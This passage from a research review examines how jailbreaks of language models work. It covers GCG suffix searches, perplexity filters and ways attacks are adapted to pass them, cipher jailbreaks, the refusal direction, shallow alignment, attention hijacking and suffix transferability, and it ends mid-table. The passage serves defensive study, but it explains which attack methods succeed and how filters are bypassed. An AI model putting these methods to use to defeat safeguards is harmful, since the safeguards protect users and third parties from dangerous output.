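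Because so many things changed at once, these figures can't show how much success an attacker gives up for fluency. They do show that a search over tokens can find low-perplexity jailbreaks, even for models whose safety training was fairly strong for the time. It is less certain that the prompts look natural to people. Thompson and Sklar describe them as similar to human writing but considered human evaluation too expensive. The examples they print ramble and change subject abruptly.

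Two studies from 2026, neither involving jailbreaks, suggest that adding a fluency penalty is not enough if the rest of the search stays the same. *ADAPT* (2026) looked for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. Three raters, one of them an author, judged how interpretable the prompts were. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not significantly improve the ratings, but a hybrid search produced clearly more interpretable prompts.

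Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, explain the noise as a mistake in how researchers pose the problem. An ordinary search looks for the prompt q that makes an answer a most likely, so it minimises −log P(a | q). Many strings can do this well, and hardly any of them are sentences. If the aim is to find a prompt that somebody might plausibly have written to get that answer, Bayes' rule adds a second term, and the search should minimise

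−log P(a | q) − log P(q)

where P(q) is the probability of the prompt itself. They tested this on 371 ordinary questions and answers with a model of one billion parameters. Plain GCG often made the answer more probable than the original human question did, at the cost of almost all fluency. Adding the second term to GCG removed that excess, but the prompts were still noticeably less fluent than human questions when the search started from random tokens.

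Nando Tezoh and colleagues got the most fluent prompts by changing the search as well. They drafted each prompt with a model trained to write backwards from the answer, then used a language model to propose edits. These prompts were only slightly less effective than the human questions. The test model was small and the task gave no cause for refusal, so the results might not apply to jailbreaks. Still, they fit those of *ADAPT* and *FLRT*. A search that starts from noise and changes one token at a time can get stuck among unreadable strings even when its objective favours readable text.

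Newer methods avoid the difficulty by generating fluent text from the start. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) uses language models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it left to right. It reports that the resulting jailbreaks are fluent and have low perplexity.

### One limit on naturalness for every attack

An unconstrained suffix and a fluent prompt are hard to compare fairly, because a filter would block the suffix but not the prompt. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, first posted in 2024, held both to the same perplexity limit. They counted bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens, in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code. A bigram's probability is its count divided by the count of its first token, with a small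 correction so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. The model consists only of counts, unlike a neural network, so anyone can look up which pairs raised a prompt's perplexity.

The filter scores every window of eight tokens and rejects a prompt if any window exceeds a perplexity of 38,276. This threshold was chosen to let through 99.9% of windows of natural text. It is so lenient that a window would pass even if five of its seven bigrams each had a probability of one in a million, provided the other two each had a probability of 0.1.

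The filter cut the success rates of two unadapted attacks, GCG and the random search by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, to almost zero. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted five attacks, mostly by making them discard candidates that would fail the filter. They tested these attacks with 300 harmful requests on ten open models, each given a system prompt that stressed safety. The table gives success rates without the filter and, for the adapted attacks, with it.

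| Attack | How it produces text | Ten-model average, no filter | Ten-model average, adapted | Llama-2-7B, no filter | Llama-2-7B, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Random token swaps inside a fixed template | 89% | 82% | 82% | 63% |
| GCG | Token swaps guided by gradients | 28% | 24% | 36% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Genetic algorithm with rewriting by a language model | 22% | 19% | 1% | 0% |
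| PAIR | Prose by an attacker language model | 13% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| BEAST | Suffix built from tokens the target rates as likely | 10% | 10% | 3% | 5% |

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that discrete optimization, or direct search over tokens, clearly outperforms attacks written by language models even under the same limit. Most of that lead comes from the random search, which places its suffix inside a template that people wrote, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the machine-found tokens contribute. GCG has no such template, and its average after adaptation is only 5 percentage points above AutoDAN's and 11 above PAIR's. AutoDAN did better than GCG on four of the ten models, though by only one point on two of them.

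The setting also matters for PAIR, which succeeded for 17% to 19% of requests on Vicuna-13B here, compared with the 88% that Chao and colleagues reported with a different judge. The ranking is better evidence about attacks on small open models in this test than about the two kinds of search in general. It does show that two token-level searches kept most of their success when they could no longer use the strangest text.

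On 50 of the requests, the random search succeeded against Llama-2-7B for 90% without a filter and 62% with the lenient threshold. With a stricter threshold that let through only 95% of natural text, it had difficulty exceeding 25%. Part of the attack's success on that model therefore depended on using unusual text, or at least on being able to try it during the search. The experiment doesn't show which, because a search may miss natural suffixes that exist.

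Boreiko and colleagues also ran the random search against a filter that used Llama-2-7B itself to measure perplexity. The success rate was again 62%, but the median attack needed about 4.5 times as much computation as with the bigram filter. They argue that early tests made such filters look more robust than they were, because attacks took more computation to find even though the model had not become safer.

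A string can also pass the bigram filter without being natural language. For example, "the end of the day of the end of" contains only common pairs but is not a sentence. Which strings pass also depends on the reference text. The filter rejected 0.3% of the requests in English, none in Chinese and 68.7% in Finnish, although the translations were all ordinary prose.

### Why rare tokens help on some models

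The bigram model can trace the token pairs in a suffix to their sources. On Llama-2-7B, the unadapted random search relied heavily on pairs that never occurred in the trillion tokens, while the adapted version rarely used them. On Llama-3.1-8B, even the unadapted attack used fairly common pairs, and adaptation lowered its success only from 97% to 96%. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained the newer model against gibberish attacks. If so, the search moved towards more ordinary text because the target model had changed, even though the search objective had no fluency term.

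For most of the models tested, GCG and the random search both drew on pairs typical of computer code. Brackets and fragments of commands look like noise to someone reading an English request, but they are less unusual for a model because they are very common in the programs it was trained on. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) had already traced many optimised attacks to training on code. It also identified "glitch" tokens, odd entries in a model's vocabulary that trigger strange behaviour, as a cause.

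Optimised prompts tend to contain rare tokens even when they aren't jailbreaks. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used GCG to find strings that make a model produce the same continuation as an ordinary prompt. They worked with 17 open models of up to three billion parameters and one small model trained on children's stories. The optimised strings were mainly nouns and punctuation, and most of their tokens were rarer in the training data than those of the original prompts. This may be because models have learned little about rare tokens, which may then give the search a stronger signal.

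In both the strings and ordinary-language prompts, one token usually had far more influence than the rest, and it was often a punctuation mark. For example, a sentence about a boy named Tom playing in the grass became a list of words including "Tom", "goat", "Jazz" and "dancers", and the full stop at the end had the most influence in both versions.

### Whether the strings mean anything

In 2024, *Between the Bars* examined jailbreaks found with gradients. The attacks were far out of distribution, meaning very unlike the text the model normally processes, even compared with baseline strings of very similar meaning. A clustering algorithm, which groups items without labels, easily separated the attacks from those baselines. Yet the attacks were related in meaning to the outputs they induced. The paper's subtitle describes both findings by calling the jailbreaks "bugs that induce features".

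The objective may partly explain that relation. GCG's target text restates the request, so words on the same subject can make the target more likely. Thompson and Sklar's search, for example, put part of the target text into the prompt so that the model would repeat it. Those prompts lowered the loss, but Llama-2 was especially likely to respond to them by beginning as instructed and then refusing. A suffix's related meaning therefore doesn't prove that it persuades the model of anything.

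More recent work shows that language models can recover a good deal of meaning from text that looks like noise. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of a normal passage and inserted special characters. They then used a gradient-guided search to swap tokens so that two small models could more easily reconstruct the original. The resulting strings mix words with scraps of code and foreign languages.

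They then gave the strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked ordinary questions about the content. For passages about invented things, which the models could not know from training, average accuracy was 98% with the original text, 80% with the noisy strings and 54% with the shuffled starting point. For simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 88%, 54% and 27%. The search had therefore added information that these five models could use, even though it was run on two different ones.

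Many of the original words survived, however. In one example about starfish, the numbers and most of the nouns remain among the junk. Duan and colleagues conclude that the models filter out irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest. This makes their strings closer to a badly damaged message than to a secret language. A jailbreak suffix has no original message to preserve, so the result shows that noise can carry meaning to a model, but not that jailbreak suffixes work this way.

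Text can also become unnatural without any token search. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) deleted parts of ordinary example prompts until they no longer read as language, and found that what was left performed as well as prompts from established optimisation methods. A prompt can therefore work without the grammar that people use to judge whether it is natural, though the paper leaves open why.

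### Unreadable attacks by people

The persona prompts people wrote in 2023 read much more like natural language than the jailbreaks specialists have written recently. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* covers 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers. Of those 19, 14 came from outside testers in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people to report jailbreaks, or from professional red-teaming organisations. The other five came from academic papers. Some of the ciphers replace letters with emoji or runes, and one writes them as chess openings. Only two of the 28 jailbreaks are strings that an algorithm found.

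Most jailbreaks in this hand-picked set don't defeat the classifiers that Anthropic currently deploys, but the set shows that experienced people choose unreadable text when they have a reason to. Many of these jailbreaks targeted biological-weapons safeguards, which include classifiers that screen for dangerous content, and a cipher hides that content. Perplexity filters gave algorithms the opposite incentive, to make attacks readable, so defences shaped the style of both human and machine attacks.

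Perplexity doesn't reliably pick out these human attacks either. When the researchers measured it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the jailbreaks that added the most tokens tended to have lower perplexity. The longest ciphers turn each letter into symbols that repeat often and are easy to predict one at a time, so the text can score as fairly predictable even when it is meaningless to a reader. The researchers did not run such text through a filter.

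Naturalness distinguishes a persona prompt from an unconstrained suffix quite well, but it is a poor guide to whether a person or a machine found the attack. Unreadability is mostly a by-product of how researchers set up the search, although rare text made attacks on some models noticeably easier to find. The more lasting difference among unreadable attacks is whether they contain a message, as a cipher does and a suffix may not, and a perplexity score cannot detect that.

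## What the attacks do inside the model

To investigate whether two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness, researchers look at activations, the numbers a model computes as it turns a prompt into a reply, because comparing the wording cannot settle the question. A language model is a stack of layers, and it keeps a list of thousands of numbers for each token. Each layer adds to this list, which researchers call the residual stream. Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The list for the last token before the reply has to contain whatever the model will use to choose the first word of the reply.

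### The refusal direction

A list of numbers marks a point in space, so the difference between two lists gives a direction. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones at the end of the chat template, just before the reply begins. *HARC* describes the calculation. They averaged the activations over a set of harmful requests, averaged them again over harmless requests, and subtracted:

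v = (mean for harmful requests − mean for harmless requests) / length of that difference

Suppose each list had just two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 4, leaves the direction (1, 0). Only the first number distinguishes the two groups. Removing the direction sets that number to zero for every prompt, and adding the direction raises it.

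When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, models answered harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. The direction therefore helps cause refusal. Derya and Sunar (2026) recount in *Revisiting JBShield* that the result held in 13 chat models and that GCG's suffixes worked by suppressing the same direction.

Later work suggests that refusal is more complicated. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals due to safety, lack of ability and unclear requests. The directions differed, and the safety-related ones resembled one another most. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more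 requests, both harmful and harmless. Removing directions left other components of refusal in place.

The paper attributes this pattern to a core set of features shared by all refusals, plus other features that shape the style of particular kinds of refusal. The refusal direction is therefore a convenient summary of a larger mechanism.

### Refusal that is only a few tokens deep

Refusal also depends heavily on how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the output, a fault they called shallow alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases.

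A model with no safety training becomes almost safe when its reply starts with "I apologize, but I cannot". When Qi and colleagues supplied those words, the share of requests that the base version of Llama 2 answered harmfully fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Ordinary text rarely follows such an apology with the thing just declined, so a base model is already likely to continue with a refusal. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by teaching the model to open with an apology.

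To find out whether trained models rely on this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared them with their base versions at each token of a harmful answer. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the trained model's probability for a possible next token, q is the base model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. As an invented example, suppose the only options are refusing and complying. At the first token, the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and the base model 0.10 and 0.90, for a divergence of 2.16. Well into a harmful answer, the trained model gives them 0.55 and 0.45, and the base model 0.50 each, for a divergence of 0.005. In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

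The usual training methods give a model little reason to learn to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not start on harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on its own replies, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it is hardly ever penalised for what it would write after a harmful opening. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of the first tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

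GCG and people who ask for a cheerful opening both try to change the first few words of the model's answer. Qi and colleagues also trained a model on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn to refusal. This made the model more resistant to supplied openings, optimised suffixes and repeated sampling. All three attacks work by changing the opening, so the improvement may not extend to a pretext that makes the request seem innocent.

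*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned, though it bases this on the 2024 result. It trains models to write an assessment of the request and an explicit decision before they answer. The difference between the trained and untrained models spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. Developers can evidently move the point at which refusal happens, so an attack designed to target the opening words of an older model's response might have little effect on a model trained this way.

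### How a suffix takes over the last tokens of the prompt

GCG's suffixes do more than produce an agreeable opening. To investigate what else they do, Ben-Tov and colleagues optimised 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts.

They first looked for the path by which a suffix affects the reply. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Blocking the path to the template tokens, which come between the user's text and the reply, made almost every jailbreak fail. Blocking other paths, such as the one from the suffix to the opening words of the reply, only occasionally made a jailbreak fail.

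Blocking the path to the template tokens might defeat jailbreaks only because it stops the model from producing the agreeable opening. To rule this out, Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied the opening and repeated the test. For most suffixes, blocking the path still defeated more than 60% of the jailbreaks.

They then tried to restore failed jailbreaks, using 300 pairs of prompts in which both prompts made the same request but only one succeeded. For each pair, they copied what attention had added at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. The model then usually complied, even though the text of the failed prompt was unchanged. Copying the same information for the first few tokens of the reply helped only slightly more, so most of a suffix's effect occurs before the model begins its reply.

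To measure how far a suffix controls those last tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. Let y be everything that attention adds to the final template token at one layer, and let y_s be the part that comes from the suffix. The score is

D = (y_s · y) / (y · y)

where the dot stands for multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. If the suffix adds (3, 1) and all other tokens together add (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix scores 12/16, or 0.75, and the other tokens score 0.25. The scores always sum to 1.

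GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other kinds of suffix tested, which were random text, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, an insistent demand for a greeting, and a hand-written jailbreak with a demand for agreement. In some layers, nearly everything that attention added came from the GCG suffix and almost nothing from the harmful request. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking, and found it strongest in the suffixes that work on the most requests.

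The hand-written jailbreak is the most useful comparison because it occupies the same position as the suffix and is meant to produce the same opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe hand-written jailbreaks as strong hijackers too, and starting GCG from them gave the search a considerable head start in hijacking. On this measure, the human and machine attacks differ more in degree than in kind. But the comparison covers only a short command placed after a request. A persona prompt places hundreds of tokens before the request, and its influence may be spread quite differently.

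Weakening the hijacking made the attack succeed less often. Ben-Tov and colleagues divided the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens by ten. On 1,500 GCG prompts, 60% of which had worked, the success rate fell to 9.3% on Gemma 2, 16.3% on Qwen 2.5 and 23.7% on Llama 3.1, while scores on two general tests fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. They left open whether the same change would stop other types of jailbreak, so it is not yet known whether only suffixes depend on this path.

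*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 conference paper, offers a reason why some tokens dominate. Models give certain tokens, called attention sinks, far more attention than their content seems to warrant. Sinks are often punctuation marks, template tokens or the marker at the start of a text, and the tokens of adversarial suffixes also tend to become sinks. Amplifying the influence of the suffix's sinks raised the attack success rate by up to 276%, and attenuating it cut the rate by up to 84%. These changes are relative, so a 276% increase would take a success rate of 20% to about 75%, and an 84% cut would take one of 50% to 8%.

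The paper also connects the sinks to the refusal direction. Each sink token shifts the residual stream slightly along that direction, and over many layers the shifts add up until little of the refusal signal is left. This may help explain why Melamed, McCabe and Huang so often found that the most influential token in an optimised prompt was a punctuation mark, although their prompts were not jailbreaks.

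If suffixes work by drawing attention to themselves, the model must attend less to the harmful request. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that as GCG improves a suffix, the model attends less and less to the parts of the request that would normally trigger a refusal. The paper proposes the same account for role-play, which also surrounds an unsafe request with other text. This is plausible because long fiction gives the model much more text to attend to, but low attention to the request could accompany a successful attack without causing it.

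### Steering vectors that work across attack types

Studies of suffixes alone cannot show whether other jailbreaks work the same way. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared 25 types of jailbreak on four open chat models from 2023 and 2024. For each type that worked well, they took the model's middle-layer activations for harmful requests with the jailbreak, subtracted those for the same requests without it, and averaged the differences. The resulting jailbreak vector represents what that type of jailbreak changes in that layer.

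They then took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type and subtracted one of these vectors from the model's activations while it read the prompt and wrote its reply. If the types had nothing in common, a vector made from persona prompts should do little against a suffix attack. The table shows how many of these jailbreaks still worked, averaged over all the types tested on each model.

| Source of the vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B |
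|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| An amoral fictional character | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| A ban on apologies and words of refusal | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| A request for an encyclopaedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Random vector of the same length | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% |

Vectors from one type of jailbreak stopped nearly all the other types, including those with completely different wording. Ball and colleagues also used the vectors to cause jailbreaks. When they added the GCG vector to plain harmful requests, Vicuna 13B answered 78.6% and Qwen1.5 14B answered 92.9%, compared with 2.9% and 0% for a random vector.

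The GCG row exists because Ball and colleagues corrected their first attempt, which reused existing suffixes that worked only about 3% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A vector made from attacks that mostly fail cannot represent what makes such attacks succeed. After a reader questioned the figure, they optimised new suffixes for each model and request. The success rate rose to 85.5%, and the GCG results became consistent with those of the other types. On the fourth model, MPT 7B, even the new suffixes worked only 12.8% of the time, so the comparison omits GCG for that model.

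Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks share a common component. That seems right, but the way they built the vectors almost guarantees one. The activations with the jailbreak come mostly from requests the model went on to answer, and those without it come from requests it would mostly have refused. Every vector therefore contains the difference between refusing and answering, along with anything specific to the attack. Subtracting any of them pushes the model back towards refusal, which would stop a jailbreak regardless of the weakness it exploited.

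The vectors' cosine similarities fit this reading. They were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. If each vector combined a part shared by all types with an equally long part unrelated to any other, the cosine similarity between any two vectors would be exactly 0.5. The shared part could be a push away from refusal, and the unrelated parts could be quite different ways of achieving it.

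Ball and colleagues also tested a more specific explanation, that jailbreaks make a request seem less harmful to the model. Most successful types lowered a harmfulness signal measured at the end of the prompt, but the size of the drop did not correspond to how often they succeeded. Jailbreaks that hid the request among other writing tasks lowered the signal most but were not the most effective. On Qwen1.5 14B, a persona prompt that worked 96.9% of the time lowered it comparatively little. The measurement is also ambiguous, because at the end of the prompt the signal may reflect the decision to refuse as much as the perception of harm. When they averaged the signal over all the tokens of the request instead, the drop was smaller in three of the four models.

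In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by testing seven attack methods, including GCG, PAIR and code-completion tasks, on five models. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell safe prompts from harmful ones, and found that jailbreaks moved harmful prompts towards the safe group. They also translated the probe's direction into vocabulary, which produced a set of agreement words and a set of refusal words. They then looked for the parts of the model that promote each set. Across methods and models, jailbreaks amplified the parts that promote agreement and suppressed those that promote refusal, and these changes correlated closely with the shift towards the safe group.

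This adds detail about which parts of a model are involved, most of which are in its deeper layers. But He and colleagues chose those parts for their effect on agreeing and refusing. Any attack that turns a refusal into an agreement is likely to change them, so finding changes in them in every successful attack is weak evidence of a common cause.

### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on five open models. They then trained probes on the activations at each prompt's final token to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed. On new prompts from attack methods seen in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two.

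Kirch and colleagues tested probes on attacks they had not seen by training them on nine of the ten most successful methods and testing them on the tenth, repeating this for each method. Accuracy was often worse than guessing, and the mean was typically under 70%. Only a small share of the probes exceeded 80%. Probes did consistently better on a Mistral model that they describe as having had no safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues infer that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of a prompt, and that no single direction is common to all of them.

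An accuracy below chance means the probe had learned a pattern that usually gave the wrong answer for the new attack. This could happen even if the attacks all work the same way. Suppose one type of attack succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%. A probe can then be right 90% of the time by recognising the type, without learning why a jailbreak works. If a third type looks like the first but usually fails, the probe will be wrong about most attempts of that type. Kirch and colleagues trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, but this prevents the problem only if the numbers are also equal within each type.

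Attacks could also fail without the model refusing. The automated judge did not count incoherent or vague answers as jailbreaks, so an altered spelling could fail because the model misread it. A probe that has learned to recognise refusals can't be expected to recognise this confusion as well. Data were also scarce for some models. The best attack on Llama 3.2 3B worked 14% of the time, or about 42 times in 300 attempts.

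Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to alter activations during generation. They could nearly double the rate of harmful answers, or reduce it about as well as additional safety training did. Interventions based on non-linear probes, which can respond to combinations of features, had larger and more reliable effects than those based on a single direction. The probes therefore detected features that influence whether the model gives a harmful answer, though they may have missed others. A feature that matters for one attack may also matter for another whose success the probe failed to predict.

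Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of a shared mechanism, in which every successful jailbreak lowers the same refusal signal by the end of the prompt. If that were true, a probe trained on nine attacks should learn that signal and detect it in the tenth. Either the probes relied on features specific to the attacks in their training data, or successful jailbreaks do not all lower that signal.

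### An experiment that would separate a shared last step from a shared flaw

Ball and colleagues intervened on refusal, which any jailbreak has to overcome, while Kirch and colleagues tested whether one set of predictive features carries over from one type of attack to another. Neither experiment isolates the earlier stage at which attacks could differ. To isolate it, researchers would need to jailbreak the same model on the same requests with several types of attack, then repair one stage at a time.

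An attack that disguises the request should then respond differently from one that blocks refusal but leaves the harm visible. The table gives the expected effect of three interventions on each.

| Intervention | Attack disguises the request | Attack blocks refusal but leaves the harm visible |
|---|---|---|
| Push activations towards refusal | Stops the attack | Stops the attack |
| Restore only the model's signal of harm | Stops the attack | Has little effect |
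| Strengthen the link from harm to refusal | Has little effect | Stops the attack |

The first intervention is essentially the one Ball and colleagues used, and it gives the same result in both columns. The other two would distinguish the flaws, but they would need a control with harmless requests in the same wrapping, because an intervention that makes the model refuse everything would also appear to stop every attack. If all three interventions affected persona prompts and suffixes in the same way, the two kinds of attack would share more than the last step.

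### Attacks that disguise harm and attacks that leave it visible

The second and third interventions require signals of harm and refusal that researchers can change independently, which Zhao and colleagues showed was possible in 2025. They took a harmless request, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise, so that a judgment of harm led to a word of agreement. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The harmfulness direction had changed the model's judgment, and the refusal direction had only made a negative reply more likely.

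They then looked at three types of successful jailbreak in three models. The types were GCG suffixes, prepared templates with the harmful request inserted, and persuasive rewordings of the request. For each prompt, they compared the activations at the end of the user's text with the averages for harmful and for harmless requests. The table shows the share of successful jailbreaks whose activations were still closer to the harmful average.

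| Model | GCG suffixes | Templates | Persuasive rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

GCG suffixes rarely hid the harm. This agrees well with what Ben-Tov and colleagues found in other models using a different method. The model forms its refusal at the template tokens, and a harmful request can remain visible at the end of the user's text yet contribute almost nothing to those tokens because the suffix dominates them. The suffix then exploits the link between recognising harm and refusing, while leaving the recognition intact.

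Persuasive rewordings hid the harm much more often, though far from always. The templates acted like suffixes in the two Llama models but hid the harm in nearly half of the cases in Qwen2. The same wording can therefore exploit different flaws in different models, so an attack's text is not a reliable guide to its mechanism.

*HARC* made a similar comparison in 2026 with newer models, using DAN persona prompts, prose written by PAIR, and requests disguised as computer code. In a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, successful DAN prompts left the harm signal high but suppressed the refusal signal. PAIR's prompts produced a low harm signal and an active refusal signal. The code-based attack suppressed both signals. Qwen 2.5 7B showed similar patterns.

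PAIR's result is odd because the model answered even though its refusal signal was active at the end of the prompt. A probe that had learned to associate a low refusal signal with success would get such prompts wrong, and so could score below chance on an unfamiliar attack. This may partly explain the result of Kirch and colleagues, who tested the same two models. PAIR is also one of *HARC*'s own three examples, yet it does not fit the paper's general claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction.

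For both DAN and PAIR, the harm signal and a strong refusal signal returned while the models were writing their answers, but the models had already begun to reply and continued. Apparently a model can detect that it is writing something harmful and still not stop, much as shallow alignment would predict.

*HARC* then trained models to activate the harm and refusal signals together, which resembles the third intervention in the table. The training covered the reply as well as the prompt, because some attacks leave no harm signal in the prompt. The average success rate of four attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. The training also included explicit examples of refusal, so the improvement does not come only from the stronger link between the signals.

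These measurements suggest that jailbreaks divide by whether they change the harmful request, rather than by whether a person or a machine wrote them. DAN persona prompts, which people wrote, and GCG's noise-like suffixes, which an algorithm found, both leave the request in place and add text that stops the model from refusing it. PAIR's fluent prompts, which another language model writes, and the persuasive rewordings change the request itself, and often make it look harmless to the model.

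The grouping rests on two studies of different models, and the Qwen2 templates do not fit it neatly. *HARC* also left out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it. A direct test of the grouping would measure the harm and refusal signals for suffixes, personas and machine-written prose on a single model. Restoring the harm signal in each case would show whether its loss had caused the jailbreak.

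## Which attacks carry over to other requests and other models

Besides comparing activations inside one model, researchers can test whether attacks work on other requests and other models. If persona prompts worked on almost any request and suffixes only on the request they were fitted to, the two would probably exploit different weaknesses. The same would be true if persona prompts worked on many models and suffixes only on the model whose gradients were used to find them.

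### Suffixes that work beyond their own request

People write most jailbreak templates with a gap for the request, so each template is meant to work for any request. A DAN prompt that worked for only one question would have little value to other people. GCG, by contrast, can fit a suffix to a single request, and Zou and colleagues optimised on many requests at once when they wanted a universal suffix.

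Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* that this extra step is often unnecessary. They ran GCG separately on each of 50 harmful requests, then tried each resulting suffix on all 50. An invented example with four requests shows how they scored the results.

| Suffix optimised on | Request A | Request B | Request C | Request D | Success rate |
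|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | Fails | Works | Works | Works | 75% |
| Request B | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails | 25% |
| Request C | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails | 25% |
| Request D | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | 0% |

Only the suffix for request C works on its own request, so the individual success rate is 25%. Over all 16 combinations of suffix and request, the average success rate is 31%. The best single suffix, which came from request A, works on 75% of the requests but fails on A.

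As in the example, Huang and colleagues found that an average suffix was more likely to work on a random request than on the one it was made for, the reverse of what one would expect. On Llama 2, suffixes succeeded on their own requests 34% of the time, while the best single suffix worked on 88% of all requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%. They chose the best suffix using the same requests they scored it on, which somewhat inflates its success rate but cannot explain the result for the average suffix.

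They suggest three reasons. First, GCG finds suffixes that are far from optimal, and their quality varies a lot with the random seed. Second, some requests produce better suffixes than others, a difference that persisted over ten runs. Third, the token-forcing loss may be a poor guide, so a search aimed directly at one request could get stuck where a search aimed at another does not. If so, a suffix's success may depend heavily on an effect that the loss doesn't measure. Huang and colleagues suspect that the most universal suffixes switch off refusal in general, as well as eliciting a particular reply.

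Fewer than 10% of the suffixes were universal in this strong sense. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* reports similar variation on a larger scale, with 10,000 suffixes each for Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. Many suffixes worked on some requests and very few on others, and some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

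Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. Any words in a suffix that relate to its own request apparently do little to stop it from working on others. The strength of a suffix's attention hijacking predicts this better, since Ben-Tov and colleagues found it strongest in the most universal suffixes. A suffix that dominates the last tokens of the prompt can interfere with refusal whatever the request is about, much as a persona template can.

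Universality also depends on the model. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested models whose safety training used comparisons between answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and models whose safety training only had them imitate example answers, including refusals. On the models trained only by imitation, most suffixes optimised on 25 requests also worked on new requests from five collections, one of which had supplied the original 25.

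Those models had seemed fairly safe. One of them, trained on a few hundred safety examples, answered only 2.1% of the harmful requests in the five collections without a suffix. It had learned to refuse plain requests but remained vulnerable to suffixes. A suffix's universality on such a model partly reflects how easily the model's refusals break.

### One suffix for every request, or many tries at each

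To test whether suffixes need to fit the request, *SALSA* leaves the request out of the search. It generates suffixes with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress examples into a few numbers and rebuild them. Given random numbers, the trained network produces new strings like the examples. The examples were 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found on three open models, about three quarters of them on one model.

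For each harmful request, *SALSA* sampled 100 new suffixes and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rate was 96% on Llama 2 13B and 100% on both Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. None of the training suffixes came from these three models. AmpleGCG-Plus, a generator that takes the request as input, unlike SALSA's, scored 99%, 100% and 100% with the same number of tries. Including the request appears to help very little, although the two generators were trained on different suffixes.

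These figures do not mean that any one suffix works on 96% of requests. With a single draw, the success rate on Llama 2 13B was 5%. If every draw had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of N draws works would be

1 − 0.95^N

The table compares this with the measured rates.

| Suffixes drawn per request | Measured success rate | Rate expected from independent 5% chances |
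|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
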